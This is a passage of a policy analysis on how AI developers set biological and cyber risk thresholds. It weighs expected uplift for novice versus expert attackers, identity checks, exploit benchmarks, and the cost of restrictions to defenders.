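Anthropic said it restricted Fable 5 partly because of skilled attackers, who it argued know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026 it reported a more direct example, saying it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

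This suggests that trained scientists sometimes seek help that worries developers. It doesn't show that the scientists intended to make a weapon or that the model's advice would have worked. The public account also comes from the company that blocked them. The case is useful evidence of who might misuse a model, but it doesn't measure uplift.

Policymakers have to consider how many people are in each group as well as how much the model helps them. Suppose ten novices would attempt something dangerous, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 2%. That adds 0.1 expected successes. If one expert team would make an attempt, and the model raises its chance from 20% to 30%, that also adds 0.1. The added danger is the same, even though the model doubled the novices' chances and raised the experts' by only half.

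Evidence about novices therefore can't show which safeguards are needed for trained teams, or vice versa. If large trials with current models kept finding no benefit for novices, developers would have good reason to relax the restrictions that CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold call for. They would still need evidence about trained teams before giving everyone access to advanced help with virology. Programmes that check who a user is, such as the one for Mythos, let a developer treat the two kinds of help differently, but a skilled attacker may also be better at passing the check.

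### Working exploits and uncertain harm

People mostly agree that a model would be dangerous if it could get a novice through a whole biological weapons project, but they disagree about whether any model can. In cybersecurity, Astra's exploits plainly work, and the disagreement is about how much harm they would lead to.

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by what a model can do, so a set of working attacks can show that a model has crossed it. Google defines its cyber threshold by "additional expected harm at severe scale". An exploit test alone can't show that a model has crossed that threshold, because expected harm also depends on who would use the exploit, against whom, and how quickly defenders would respond.

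In its guidance, the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to fill this gap with detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. A company can then identify the stage that currently holds attackers back and test whether a model helps them get past it. ExploitBench measures the right ability if attackers mainly lack new exploits. But if they mainly lack time to search thousands of networks for old mistakes, a model that is cheap to run and can keep searching for long periods could do more harm than a more capable one.

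OpenAI also sets a very high bar for severe harm, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Breaking into a browser falls far short of that, although using the same ability against hospitals or power companies might not. Google doesn't recommend its highest levels of security for capable models because it expects automated defences and changes in how society protects itself to limit the damage if someone steals one.

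Restrictions can also hurt defenders, who need to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Whether restrictions do more good than harm depends on whether defenders can install fixes faster than attackers can use the flaws. Tests of the model alone can't measure this.

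Reports of real attacks provide some of the missing evidence. The NCSC's November account describes attackers using cheap models to exploit familiar weaknesses. Restricting Astra would have done little to stop those attacks. Restricting it could still delay more sophisticated attacks, but only until models with similar abilities become freely available.
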